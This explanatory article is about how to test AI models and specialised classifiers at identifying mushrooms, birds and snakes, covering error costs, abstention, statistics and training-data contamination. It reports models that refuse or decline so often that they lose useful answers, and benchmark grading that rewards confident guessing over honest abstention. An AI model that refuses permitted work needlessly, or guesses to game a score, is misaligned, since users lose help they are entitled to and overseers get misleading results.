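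*Neural Catalog* (2025) describes a hybrid system for identifying birds that looks up short descriptions instead of using a classifier's guesses. It searches summaries of more than 10,000 species, prepared from Wikipedia, and re-ranks the matches itself. It is then combined with a general model. A developer could add a new species by writing a description.

### Separating the model's share from the tool's

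When a general model with search beats a specialised tool without it, either the model or the search could be responsible. Testing both systems with and without the same search separates the two. In this invented example, a tester shows each system 100 mushroom photographs and counts the right answers:

| | Without search | With search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 60 | 78 | 18 |
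| Specialised tool | 72 | 80 | 8 |
| Specialised tool's lead | 12 | 2 | |

A bare classifier can't search the web, so the tester has to write a short program for it. The program runs each photograph through the same reverse image search, collects the species names on the matching pages, and combines them with the classifier's probabilities by a fixed rule.

Someone who compared only the general model with search and the tool without it would report a 6-point win for the general model, although in this example the specialised tool is better when both have search or neither does. Without search, the general model scores 12 points below the tool. Search adds 18 points to the general model but only 8 to the tool, so with search the general model is 2 points behind. The effect of switching from the tool to the general model is therefore −12 if search is added afterwards and −2 if it is added first.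 Averaging the two splits the 6-point win into −7 for the model and +13 for search. That is a reasonable summary if the tester needs one figure for each, but all four scores are more useful.

The tester should then check the search logs for leaks. Suppose search found the original labelled photograph in 15 of the 100 cases. Both systems got all 15 right with search, but without it the general model got 8 right and the specialised tool 11. On the remaining 85 photographs, search raises the general model from 52 right answers (61%) to 63 (74%) and the tool from 61 (72%) to 65 (76%). Excluding the leaked photographs therefore reduces the gain from search from 18 points to 13 for the general model and from 8 to 5 for the tool.

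One more run would measure how well search does alone, by taking the species name from the best-matching page without a model judging it. If that run got 75 of the 100 photographs right, the general model, which got 78 right with search, would have added only 3 correct answers.

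## How should wrong answers, warnings and refusals be scored?

Accuracy penalises all wrong names equally. Mistaking a false saffron milkcap for a saffron milk cap lowers a model's score as much as mistaking a deadly fool's funnel for the edible miller.

Quesma therefore also counted how often each model gave a poisonous mushroom the name of an edible one. In September 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most accurate models in that round, each did so for about 12% of the roughly 360 photographs of poisonous species, or about 43 photographs. Qwen3.8 27B, a small open model from Alibaba, did so for over a third. Another general model, Muse Spark 1.2, had a low rate only because it declined to guess so often.

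Accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. These are the pooled answers for the five deadly species that Quesma describes in detail:

| Deadly species | Right name | Name of an edible species | Name of another poisonous species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | 10% |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | 35% |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | 26% |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | 10% |
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | 15% |

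The rows don't add up to 100%, partly because some answers named inedible species. The models recognised the fool's funnel six times as often as the fatal dapperling, but they also called the funnel edible far more often. This is because the funnel grows in grass and resembles mushrooms that people pick to eat, while the dapperling's look-alikes include other poisonous dapperlings.

### Putting a cost on each error

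A tester can take the direction of an error into account by giving each kind of mistake a cost and averaging over all photographs. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the true species in photograph *i*, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the answer and *W* is the cost of giving that answer for that species, the expected cost is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W(y_i, a_i)$$

If *W* is 0 for a right name and 1 for any wrong one, *L* is the error rate. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024) describes a second cost, used for an earlier edition of the fungus contest. Calling a poisonous species edible cost 100, calling an edible species poisonous cost 1, and a mix-up within either group cost nothing. The official ranking used the sum of this cost and the error rate.

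| Team | Wrong species | Cost of edibility errors | Official score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IES | 27.6% | 0.081 | 0.362 |
| Jack Etheredge | 24.0% | 0.082 | 0.407 |
| upupup | 37.7% | 0.072 | 0.513 |
| chirmy | 26.9% | 0.396 | 0.667 |
| DS@GT | 39.1% | 1.604 | 2.044 |

Each column has a different winner. IES and chirmy named the wrong species about equally often, but chirmy's penalty for edibility errors was almost five times as high. IES added a rule that stopped its system from naming an edible species when there was a significant chance that the mushroom was poisonous. Teams could enter a different system for each column, so a row may describe more than one system, and the first two scores may not add up to the third.

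Picek and colleagues use the same penalties in *FungiTastic*, but neither work derives the figure of 100. It implies that eating a doubtful mushroom is the better choice whenever the chance that it is poisonous is below 1 in 101. Few people would knowingly take a risk that high for a meal. According to *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, the first symptoms of death cap poisoning appear eight to ten hours after the meal on average. After up to two days of vomiting and diarrhoea, the patient seems to recover while the liver and kidney damage gets worse, and in some cases only a liver transplant can save them.

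A single penalty also treats all poisonous species alike, although Quesma's list separates deadly ones, such as the death cap, from poisonous ones, such as the fly agaric. FungiTastic's *Cost-sensitive Classification* page lets testers set their own penalties. A ranking that stays the same at penalties of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 is much more convincing than one that holds only at 100.

### From an error rate to the risk of a meal

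A forager who has just read "edible" needs to know how likely it is that the mushroom is poisonous anyway. The 12% rate doesn't answer that, because it starts from mushrooms that are known to be poisonous. Bayes' rule turns it round. Let *b* be the share of photographed mushrooms that are poisonous, *f* the share of poisonous ones that the model calls edible, and *g* the share of edible ones that it calls edible, whether or not it gets the species right. Then

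$$P(\text{poisonous} \mid \text{called edible}) = \frac{f\,b}{f\,b + g\,(1-b)}$$

For the best Gemini models, *f* is about 0.12. Quesma gives no overall figure for *g*, so suppose it is 0.90. Suppose also that only 5% of the mushrooms are poisonous, because a careful forager mostly photographs familiar edible kinds. Of 1,000 mushrooms, the model would label as edible 6 of the 50 poisonous ones and 855 of the 950 edible ones. So 6 of the 861 mushrooms it calls edible, or 0.7%, would be poisonous.

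The base rate of poisonous mushrooms should be higher for someone who photographs whatever they come across. Zhang and Hu (2026), in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a Chinese state television report, quote an expert who says about 1,000 edible species and 400 to 600 poisonous ones have been recorded in China, which makes about a third of the two groups poisonous. Counting species is only a rough substitute for counting individual mushrooms, but it gives a second case to work with.

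| Share of photographed mushrooms that are poisonous | Risk after "edible" if *f* = 12% | Risk after "edible" if *f* = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| One third | 6.3% | 16% |

The same model is nine times as dangerous for someone who photographs mushrooms indiscriminately as for a careful forager. Even a careful forager who eats 20 different finds in a season because the model called them edible has about a 13% chance of eating at least one poisonous mushroom, if the errors are independent.

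These figures leave out mushrooms that are inedible but harmless, and they average over 19 poisonous species with about the same number of photographs of each. In a meadow where the usual poisonous mushroom is the fool's funnel, the risk would be much higher. Zhang and Hu report that a family of three in Guizhou province fell ill in July after an AI tool told them that a wild mushroom was not poisonous.

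### What the models wrote in an ordinary chat

The five-name format behind the 12% figure did not allow warnings. In its chat test with the 360 photographs of poisonous species, Quesma also counted how often the nine models asked for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside, a spore print or the habitat.

| Model | Named the right species | Asked for more evidence when right | Asked for more evidence when wrong |
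|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 74% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 67% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% |

The models still gave poisonous mushrooms the names of edible ones, but almost always with a warning. A model called a poisonous mushroom edible without a warning in only one of the 3,240 answers, when Gemini 3.8 Flash mistook the brown roll-rim for a shiitake. Quesma also points out four answers from Claude models with weaker warnings than usual.

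A warning that appears under nearly every answer can't help the reader tell the good answers from the bad. Requests for more evidence are more useful, but only from some models. GPT-6 Astra made one in about 96% of its answers, so a request from Astra is little help in judging whether its guess is right. Gemini 3.8 Flash made one in about half. If every answer that didn't count as right was wrong, then about 14% of the Gemini answers without a request were wrong, compared with 36% of all its answers. The absence of a request from Gemini is therefore a useful signal, but Gemini still gave a wrong name without requesting more evidence for about 25 of the 360 photographs, while Astra never did.

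Astra seems to have lost many right answers by being cautious. But the reported fall from 54% to 32% probably overstates the loss, because the 54% seems to cover the edible species as well. When forced to answer, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 7 or 8 points lower on the poisonous species than on all the photographs. If Astra did too, its score fell from about 46%, a loss of about 14 points instead of 22. That would still be the largest fall of the nine.

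Counting warnings also misses bad advice. Four of the nine answers to the death cap photograph mentioned tasting a small piece, which foragers do to tell brittlegills apart. All four also warned against eating the mushroom, and Quesma's annotations don't mark any of the tasting suggestions as dangerous. The one answer that listed the death cap as a leading candidate told the user never to let a wild mushroom touch their mouth.

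An answer can also be useful without giving the right name. When asked about the fool's funnel, one model wrote that it could not identify the mushroom with confidence, listed several groups it might belong to, and mentioned the fool's funnel and young *Amanita* species as dangerous possibilities. Quesma appears to have counted this as naming only a genus, but for someone deciding whether to cook the mushroom, it is as useful as the right name.

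### Scoring a refusal

Tests that let a system decline to answer should report two figures. Coverage is the share of photographs for which the system gives a name, and accuracy on answered items is the share of those names that are right. Ordinary accuracy is the two multiplied together, so it counts every refusal as a wrong answer, even when declining was wise. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) sensibly avoids treating low coverage as a failure without also reporting the error rate among the answers given.

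Here are three invented systems, each tested on 100 photographs. A wrong name adds 1 penalty point, plus 1 more if the system calls an edible species poisonous, or 100 more if it calls a poisonous species edible.

| | Names everything | Names when fairly sure | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Accuracy on answered items | 65% | 83% | – |
| Ordinary accuracy | 65% | 50% | 0% |
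| Harmless mix-ups | 25 | 8 | 0 |
| Edible called poisonous | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Poisonous called edible | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected cost if declining costs 1 | 4.41 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Expected cost if declining costs 3 | 4.41 | 2.31 | 3.00 |

The system that names everything ranks first on ordinary accuracy, despite making four potentially deadly mistakes, but last on expected cost. If the penalty for declining is small, however, a system that never answers ranks first on expected cost, much as Muse Spark 1.2 looked safe because it gave little information. Someone has to decide how much a missing answer harms the user, and no value is neutral. A beginner with a basket of unknown mushrooms loses little, since the advice not to eat them is what they need, but for a botanist surveying a meadow, a missing answer defeats the purpose of using the tool.

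Ordinary accuracy also affects how models behave, because developers train and compare models on tests that use it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such tests reward unwarranted guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and declining earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores better on average, however small *p* is. In a 2025 preprint of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers simply as right or wrong.

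Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 50% a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at 90% it costs 9. A model that knows the rule and judges its own confidence well will answer exactly when it should.

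A penalty of 100 for a deadly mistake corresponds to a confidence target of about 99%. But a single target is wrong for mushrooms, because the penalty should depend on which species the model names. A model should be almost certain before it names an edible species, while a 30% suspicion of a death cap is worth mentioning.

### Birds that one photograph cannot settle

To test whether models decline to answer when they should, a tester needs photographs that nobody can identify. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,253 of them from iNaturalist. The site's users had identified each bird only to genus, and their discussion gave a reason, such as a poor picture, a hidden feature or the need to hear the bird's call. An expert annotator checked a subset. The test also includes 31,885 answerable photographs of species from the same genera, for which users had agreed on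 the species.

The general models did badly even on the answerable photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 12.7% of the species correctly and GPT-5 named 10.4%. They did better on genus, at 52.8% and 45.6%. Both ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, and newer models have since replaced them. BioCLIP, a specialised tool, got 17.0% of the species right. Its successor, BioCLIP-2, reached 41%, but Lawrence and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because its training data included 18,007 of the answerable photographs.

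The abstention test made each system decline whenever its highest probability fell below a threshold, and tried every threshold. The resulting score is the chance that a system is less confident about a random unanswerable photograph than about a random answerable one, so assigning confidence at random would score 50%. The best system, SigLIP, scored 53.2%. BioCLIP scored 49.6%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than chance, scoring between 44% and 47%.

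Better classifiers were not clearly better at abstaining. In the MetaCLIP family of encoders, the largest version had a higher classification score than the smallest (66.0 against 54.2) but a lower abstention score (42.5% against 47.2%). Lawrence and colleagues report no significant correlation between the two abilities across the encoders. They print a coefficient of 0.60, which would be strong, but their published scores for the ten encoders give about −0.2, which fits their conclusion better.

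The scores below 50% may reflect differences between the two sets more than overconfidence. Only 61 genera, led by crows and gulls, supply 85% of the unanswerable photographs, while the answerable ones cover thousands of species from around the world, many of them obscure. A model may therefore be less confident about a clear photograph of an obscure species than about a blurred one of a crow. GPT-5 got the genus right more often on the unanswerable photographs (58.6%) than on the answerable ones, which supports this explanation. Comparing answerable and unanswerable photographs within each genus would remove much of the problem.

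The prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses. When Lawrence and colleagues asked only for the species, the open models they tested seldom declined. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if unsure raised its average refusal rate on the unanswerable photographs from 15% to 67%. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could move InternVL3's rate from about 3% to 23%, whereas Gemma 3 hardly ever declined whatever the wording. A refusal rate from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model.

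The models also gave poor reasons for declining. They tended to cite poor picture quality, even when the real problem was the angle, and almost never mentioned that the bird's call was needed. The reason matters because a user can retake a blurred picture, but another photograph won't help if the call is needed. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that three frontier models declined when an image or text was missing but tried to answer from degraded or contradictory evidence. A forager's mushroom photograph is usually degraded evidence, with the cap in poor light and the base of the stem still in the ground.

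Unanswerable photographs also lower the information ceiling. If *P*(*s* | photo *i*) is the probability of species *s* given everything that photograph *i* shows, then

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_s P(s \mid \text{photo}_i)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 photographs show enough to identify the species, 15 leave two species equally likely, and 5 leave five species equally likely. The highest expected score is then 80 + 7.5 + 1 = 88.5%. A system that scores 85% on these photographs is only 3.5 points below that ceiling, although it is 15 points short of 100%.

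A test that requires an answer for every photograph can't distinguish a system that can pick out the 20 doubtful ones from a system that answers them all with equal confidence, because both score about 88.5%. If systems may decline, the first can answer the other 80 with no mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that language models in general will never reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no answer, but that they can avoid errors by abstaining. Asking for another photograph is better still, since a picture of the stem's base may settle a doubtful case.

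### Inability, caution and policy

A model may give no name because it can't identify the subject, because its confidence is too low, or because its developer doesn't allow it to answer. Developer policy can have a large effect on tests with faces. When OpenAI prepared the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images, the model could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. OpenAI then disabled the feature. In tests on celebrities, politicians and its own staff, OpenAI reported that it could make the model refuse to identify people more than 98% of the time. A tester who scored those refusals as errors would have wrongly concluded that the model could recognise almost nobody.

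Other developers have similar rules. Anthropic's 2025 documentation says that Claude will refuse to name people in images, and AWS's *Image understanding limitations* says the same of Amazon's Nova models. Specialised tools such as Clearview AI and PimEyes are built to identify faces, so comparing these models with them would mostly measure the developers' rules. Refusals under such rules should be counted separately from the accuracy figure.

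However, refusals can deprive users of something valuable. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4V System Card* describes complaints from blind testers of the app Be My AI, who wanted to know what the people around them looked like, as sighted people do. They were asking for descriptions of faces, which is a different task from naming the people.

With mushrooms the reason for a refusal is harder to see, because "I can't identify this from a photo" fits all three. A model's own explanation is not reliable evidence, given how often the bird models misstated their reasons. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines how both the answer and the stated reason for refusing change with the instructions and the model's training while the picture and question stay the same. Two extra runs tell a tester more:

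| Why the model gives no name | If pressed for its best guess | If shown a clearer photograph |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know the species | Is rarely right | Still can't name it |
| It isn't sure enough | Is often right | Names it more readily |
| Its developer forbids an answer | Still refuses | Still refuses |

GPT-6 Astra's low score in the chat seems to be due mainly to caution. It identified many more photographs of the same kind correctly when the prompt required names.

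### Forced answers or ordinary use?

Some testers prefer forced answers because they show what a model can identify. A bare classifier always returns a ranked list of species, so a general model would lose points for declining to answer. Forced answers are also easier to repeat, since a small change in the prompt's wording can multiply a model's refusals. Companies also use models this way when they build apps that ask for a name and display it without the surrounding text. In Quesma's view, a developer who leaves no room for warnings becomes responsible for communicating the risk.

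The opposite view is that only ordinary use matters. People who find a mushroom ask what it is, and what they do next depends on the whole reply. On this view, the forced test requests five Latin names in a computer-readable format, which hardly anyone does in ordinary use, and it hides the difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash, which named twice as many poisonous species in the chat, and GPT-6 Astra, which never gave a wrong answer without asking for more evidence.

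The forced test is the right way to compare a general model's knowledge with a classifier's, as long as the result isn't taken as a measure of safety. The ordinary chat matters more for advising people whether to rely on a chatbot to tell them what is safe to eat, and its errors should be scored by the harm they could do. That score depends on how many people heed a warning, which no test here has measured. If nine in ten do, a dangerous error with a warning does a tenth as much harm on average as one without, and Gemini's greater knowledge could make up for its weaker caution. If hardly anyone does, giving a poisonous mushroom an edible name does nearly as much harm in the chat as in the list of five.

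## How many images are needed, and what should be reported?

Readers usually want to know how a system would do on photographs like those in the test, but its score on a small test can differ a lot from its score on other, similar photographs. Roboflow's identification benchmark has only 32 images, and three entries scored 100%. A model that could answer 95% of all questions of this kind would still have a 19% chance (0.95<sup>32</sup>) of getting all 32 right.

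A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. For a perfect score, its lower end is the accuracy at which 32 right answers out of 32 would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$p^{32} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.891$$

A score of 100% on this benchmark is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 89%. One of the perfect scores appears in the table as "100.0% ±0.0", but Roboflow explains that the ± is half the gap between a model's best and worst runs, not a confidence interval. It measures how much the score changes when the same model answers the same 32 questions again.

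### Is 54% better than 51%?

With more photographs, a simpler formula works. For a score *p* on *N* photographs, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

GPT-6 Astra's 54% on Quesma's 1,040 photographs has a margin of 3.0 points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51%. If the two models had each answered a separate random set of 1,040 photographs, the margin on the difference between them would be

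$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{1040} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{1040}} = 4.3 \text{ points}$$

Astra's true lead could then be anything from −1 to +7 points, so we could not tell from the two scores which model is better. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 11-point lead over Astra is much larger than the margin of error.

But Astra and Fable answered the same photographs, and that allows a more sensitive test. Photographs that both models got right, or both got wrong, say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If *b* is the number of photographs that only the first model got right and *c* the number that only the second got right, it calculates

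$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

When two models are equally good, this exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here is an invented breakdown that fits the two published scores:

| | Fable right | Fable wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Astra right | 480 | 82 |
| Astra wrong | 50 | 428 |

The statistic is 32² / 132 = 7.8, so Astra's lead would be hard to attribute to chance. If Astra alone had been right on 222 photographs and Fable alone on 190, the scores would still be 54% and 51%, but the statistic would be 2.5, and the lead could easily be luck. The 3-point lead passes the test if exactly one of the two models was right on 266 photographs or fewer, about a quarter of the total. Anyone can count these photographs in Quesma's published answers. Pairing requires no extra testing, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it for comparisons in general.

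Even a paired comparison is weak when the test is very small. If one model gets all 32 of Roboflow's images right and another misses four, all four disagreements favour the first model. Four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the first model is better. The second model would have to miss six images before the probability fell below 5%. Roboflow's table has 114 entries, counting low and high effort separately, and the top 92 each average fewer than six misses, so a perfect score is not clearly better than the scores in about four-fifths of the table.

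A table of nine models contains 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, one or two pairs would probably still show a significant difference at the 5% level by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, compares every pair and uses a stricter threshold to allow for this.

### Twenty photographs of one species

These calculations treat every photograph as a separate piece of evidence. Photographs of the same species are more alike than that, since a model that has never learned the fatal dapperling will probably miss all 20 of them. Survey statisticians measure the effect with a formula by Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

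$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here *n̄* is the average number of photographs per species, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a species are. *ρ* is 0 if knowing the species doesn't help predict whether the model was right, and 1 if the model gets either all or none of each species' photographs right. Dividing the number of photographs by the design effect gives the number of independent photographs that would be equally informative.

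Quesma has about 19 photographs per species. The accuracies it gives for eight species range from 5% to 82%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests a *ρ* of about 0.25. This estimate is rough because Quesma chose those eight species to illustrate mistakes. It gives a design effect of 1 + 0.25 × 17.9 = 5.5. The 1,040 photographs then give about as much information as 190 independent ones, and the margin of error on Astra's score grows from 3 points to 7.

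Whether to apply this correction depends on the claim. The smaller margin is enough for a claim about how Astra does on exactly these 55 species, because a new test would cover the same species. A claim about the mushrooms a forager might meet needs the larger margin, because the 55 are then a sample, and another tester could have picked easier or harder species. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance and misstate the uncertainty.

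The correction is probably smaller when comparing two models, since both tend to struggle with the same species. A tester can calculate an interval for the difference between the models by drawing 55 species at random from the 55, allowing repeats, and calculating the difference on all the photographs of the species drawn. After the tester does this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such methods need about 50 groups, so Quesma has just enough species.

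Such mistakes appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical tests of language models are 40% to 60% too small. A reported margin of error of 3 points should then be between 5 and 7.5 points.

Photographs of the same individual mushroom are even more alike. FungiTastic has 615,000 photographs of 340,000 finds, so a tester should take one photograph per find or treat photographs from the same find as a group.

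### More runs or more photographs?

A bare classifier normally gives the same answer every time it processes the same file. General models may not, because they choose words partly at random. NAAIMES, a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, says in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that answers can vary even at the setting that should remove this randomness, for example because of how the provider batches requests. It advises running each question several times.

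When a model is run several times on the same photographs, the tester should average each photograph's results across the runs, then calculate the confidence interval from those averages. Treating every answer as a separate question makes the interval too narrow. For example, three perfect runs on Roboflow's 32 images produce 96 right answers, and counting them as 96 questions would give a lower bound of 96% instead of 89%.

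Repeating the test also narrows the margin of error less than adding photographs does. Suppose a quarter of the variation in Astra's results comes from the model changing its answers between runs and the rest from differences between photographs. Running the test three times would cut the 3.0-point margin to 2.8, while testing three times as many photographs once each would take the same number of requests and cut it to 1.7.

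### How many photographs are enough?

The number depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. For two systems tested on the same photographs, an approximate formula is

$$N = \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where *δ* is the true lead and *d* is the share of photographs on which exactly one system is right. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% threshold. The table assumes that *d* is a quarter and that both systems score around 50%.

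| True lead | Both systems see the same photographs | Each system sees its own photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 390 each |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,570 each |
| 3 points | 2,200 | 4,400 each |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 39,200 each |

By this formula, Quesma's 1,040 photographs are enough to reliably detect a lead of a little over 4 points. The figures assume that the photographs are independent, so a tester with many photographs of each species needs more.

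Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues first tested two Qwen3-VL models on 100 animal pictures, and the one with 4 billion parameters seemed to do worse than the one with 2 billion. The difference disappeared when they added 100 more pictures, with the two models scoring 30.9% and 31.0%.

Measuring the rate of a rare but dangerous error takes far more photographs than measuring average accuracy. If a model never calls a death cap edible in 20 photographs of death caps, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 death cap photographs with no such error. In Quesma's chat test, GPT-6 Astra never gave a wrong answer without asking for more evidence. By the same calculation, its true rate of such answers could still be up to 0.8%.

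### Which photographs?

More photographs of the wrong kind only make the wrong answer more precise. Where accuracy for each species is available, anyone can recalculate the headline figure for a different mix of species:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_s w_s a_s$$

Here *a<sub>s</sub>* is the accuracy on species *s* and *w<sub>s</sub>* is that species' share of the photographs. Below are the pooled accuracies Quesma published, and the two unequal mixes are invented.

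| Species | Accuracy | Equal numbers | Autumn walk | Poisons centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasol mushroom | 82% | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| False saffron milkcap | 29% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Death cap | 46% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| **Headline accuracy** | | **45%** | **63%** | **41%** |

The same answers can produce a headline figure anywhere from 41% to 63%. Recalculating also makes the result less precise. With 20 photographs of each species, the autumn figure depends mostly on the 20 parasols, so the 100 photographs give only about as much precision as 48 would.

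Using the same number of photographs for each species makes it possible to compare species, but requires enough photographs of each. Random sampling follows the collection's mix but can miss many species. When Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues drew 100 pictures at random from a pool of 96 animal species, only 55 species turned up. For a second set, they took 20 pictures per species, and only 18 species had enough. Where possible, testers should collect equal numbers and publish the accuracy for each species, so that readers can weight the results by their own mix of species.

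The quality and framing of the pictures also matter. In the same study, BioCLIP's accuracy was 18 points lower on camera-trap pictures, and even on clear photographs it fell from 94% with the whole frame to 89% when the researchers cropped the picture to the animal. The researchers dropped one camera-trap collection because nearly all of it failed their quality checks. That was reasonable, but it means we can learn little from their results about cameras that take similar pictures. An app's users will take some bad photographs, so a test of an app should include them.

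Species also differ by region. Quesma started from the 47 species on Poland's official list of mushrooms that can be sold, but only 37 were in the Danish collection, so its test did not cover the other ten. GBIF's *Mediated Machine Vision* page for a model trained on Danish fungus records warns that the model may not work on species common in other regions, or on cultivated or harvested mushrooms, such as those in a basket.

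### Were the photographs in the training data?

The FungiTastic photographs were public before developers released the 2026 models, so some models may have trained on them. If a model remembers the correct answers for a share *m* of the test photographs and identifies a share *a* of the rest, it scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. A model that remembers 10% and can identify 55% of the rest would score 59.5%. It is unclear from Quesma's results whether this happened.

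The best check for memorisation is to use photographs taken after the model's training ended and never posted online. New photographs may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so the tester needs a control. BEiT, the classifier trained on Danish records up to the end of 2021, could serve as one. Suppose Gemini scored 65% on the 2023 photographs and 53% on new ones of the same species, while BEiT went from 75% to 73%. The new photographs would seem to be about 2 points harder, which would leave 10 points of Gemini's 12-point drop unexplained. With 1,040 photographs in each set, the margin of error on those 10 points would be between 5 and 6 points, so a likely explanation would be that Gemini had memorised some of the old photographs.

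Another option is to keep the labels secret. NAAIMES notes that keeping a test's questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. NIST scheduled a programme to start in summer 2026 that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. The first tasks cover quantum devices, genomics and video, and NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. Labels are harder to keep secret for wild mushrooms, because people who post their finds online usually post the names too.

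Scores also partly reflect luck if testers try ten prompts on the test photographs and report the best result. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of a test for choosing prompts and settings and the rest for the final score, but it adds that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. Following those percentages would leave Quesma with only 208 to 312 photographs for the final score. FungiTastic allows a better split, because testers can choose prompts on photographs from 2022 and keep all those from 2023 for the final score.

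### Advertised and measured accuracy

Sellers of identification apps often quote an accuracy without saying where it came from. In *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms*, Hosemann, Gries and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 apps and websites for preventing or treating snakebites, found in a September 2024 search. Thirteen claimed to identify snakes from photographs using AI. One claimed an impossible accuracy of more than 100% for each identification.

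The researchers left out apps with unrealistic claims and chose three that seemed credible. They tested these on 24 photographs, two each of 12 medically important venomous snakes.

| Result | Frog Identifier Reptile ID | Snake ID – reptile identifier | AI.Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right species | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Another venomous snake | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| A non-venomous snake | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Not a snake | 1 | 5 | 0 |
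| No result | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The sample is small but large enough to show that the first two apps differ, with a 95% interval of 33% to 74% for the better one and 1% to 27% for the other. Snake ID also called ten of the 24 venomous snakes harmless, an error that could persuade someone not to go to hospital. AI.Nature's zero isn't comparable with the other apps' results, because it gave no answers that could be right or wrong.

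The better app's score of 13 out of 24 may even overstate its accuracy. The photographs came from iNaturalist, so the apps' developers could have trained on them, and none of the developers disclosed their training or test data. Most of the apps relied on their own confidence scores. Four other AI apps disappeared before the researchers could evaluate them. These findings apply to the apps as they were about two years ago, and current versions may be better or worse.

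### What a report must state

A reader can't judge a score without knowing how the tester produced it. For a comparison of a general model and a specialised tool on mushrooms, the report needs at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model and date | The exact version, the provider, the reasoning effort and the days on which the test ran |
| Access | Whether the system had only the image, or also cropping, location, search or another classifier |
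| Prompt | The full wording, and how many others the tester tried and on which photographs |
| Answer matching | How a written answer became a species, which synonyms counted, and how often people agreed with an automatic marker |
| Photographs | Their source, number and mix of species, how the tester chose them, and since when they have been public |
| Labels | Who assigned them, and whether from a photograph, the specimen or DNA |
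| Missing answers | How many there were, whether they were refusals or technical failures, and how they affected the score |
| Error costs | How many poisonous species the system called edible, and any penalty applied |
| Uncertainty | The interval, the number of runs, and whether the calculation grouped photographs by species |
| Comparison system | Its version, training data, list of species and settings, and whether it saw the same photographs |
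| Intended use | What the result should not be used for |

Missing answers can account for much of a reported gap. In the study by Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model gave no usable answer to 48.7% of the multiple-choice questions on camera-trap pictures, and the researchers scored these as wrong. BioCLIP always chooses a name, so part of its lead over that model comes from the Qwen model's failure to answer in the required form. The 8-billion-parameter version had the lowest failure rate, so its comparison with BioCLIP is the most reliable.

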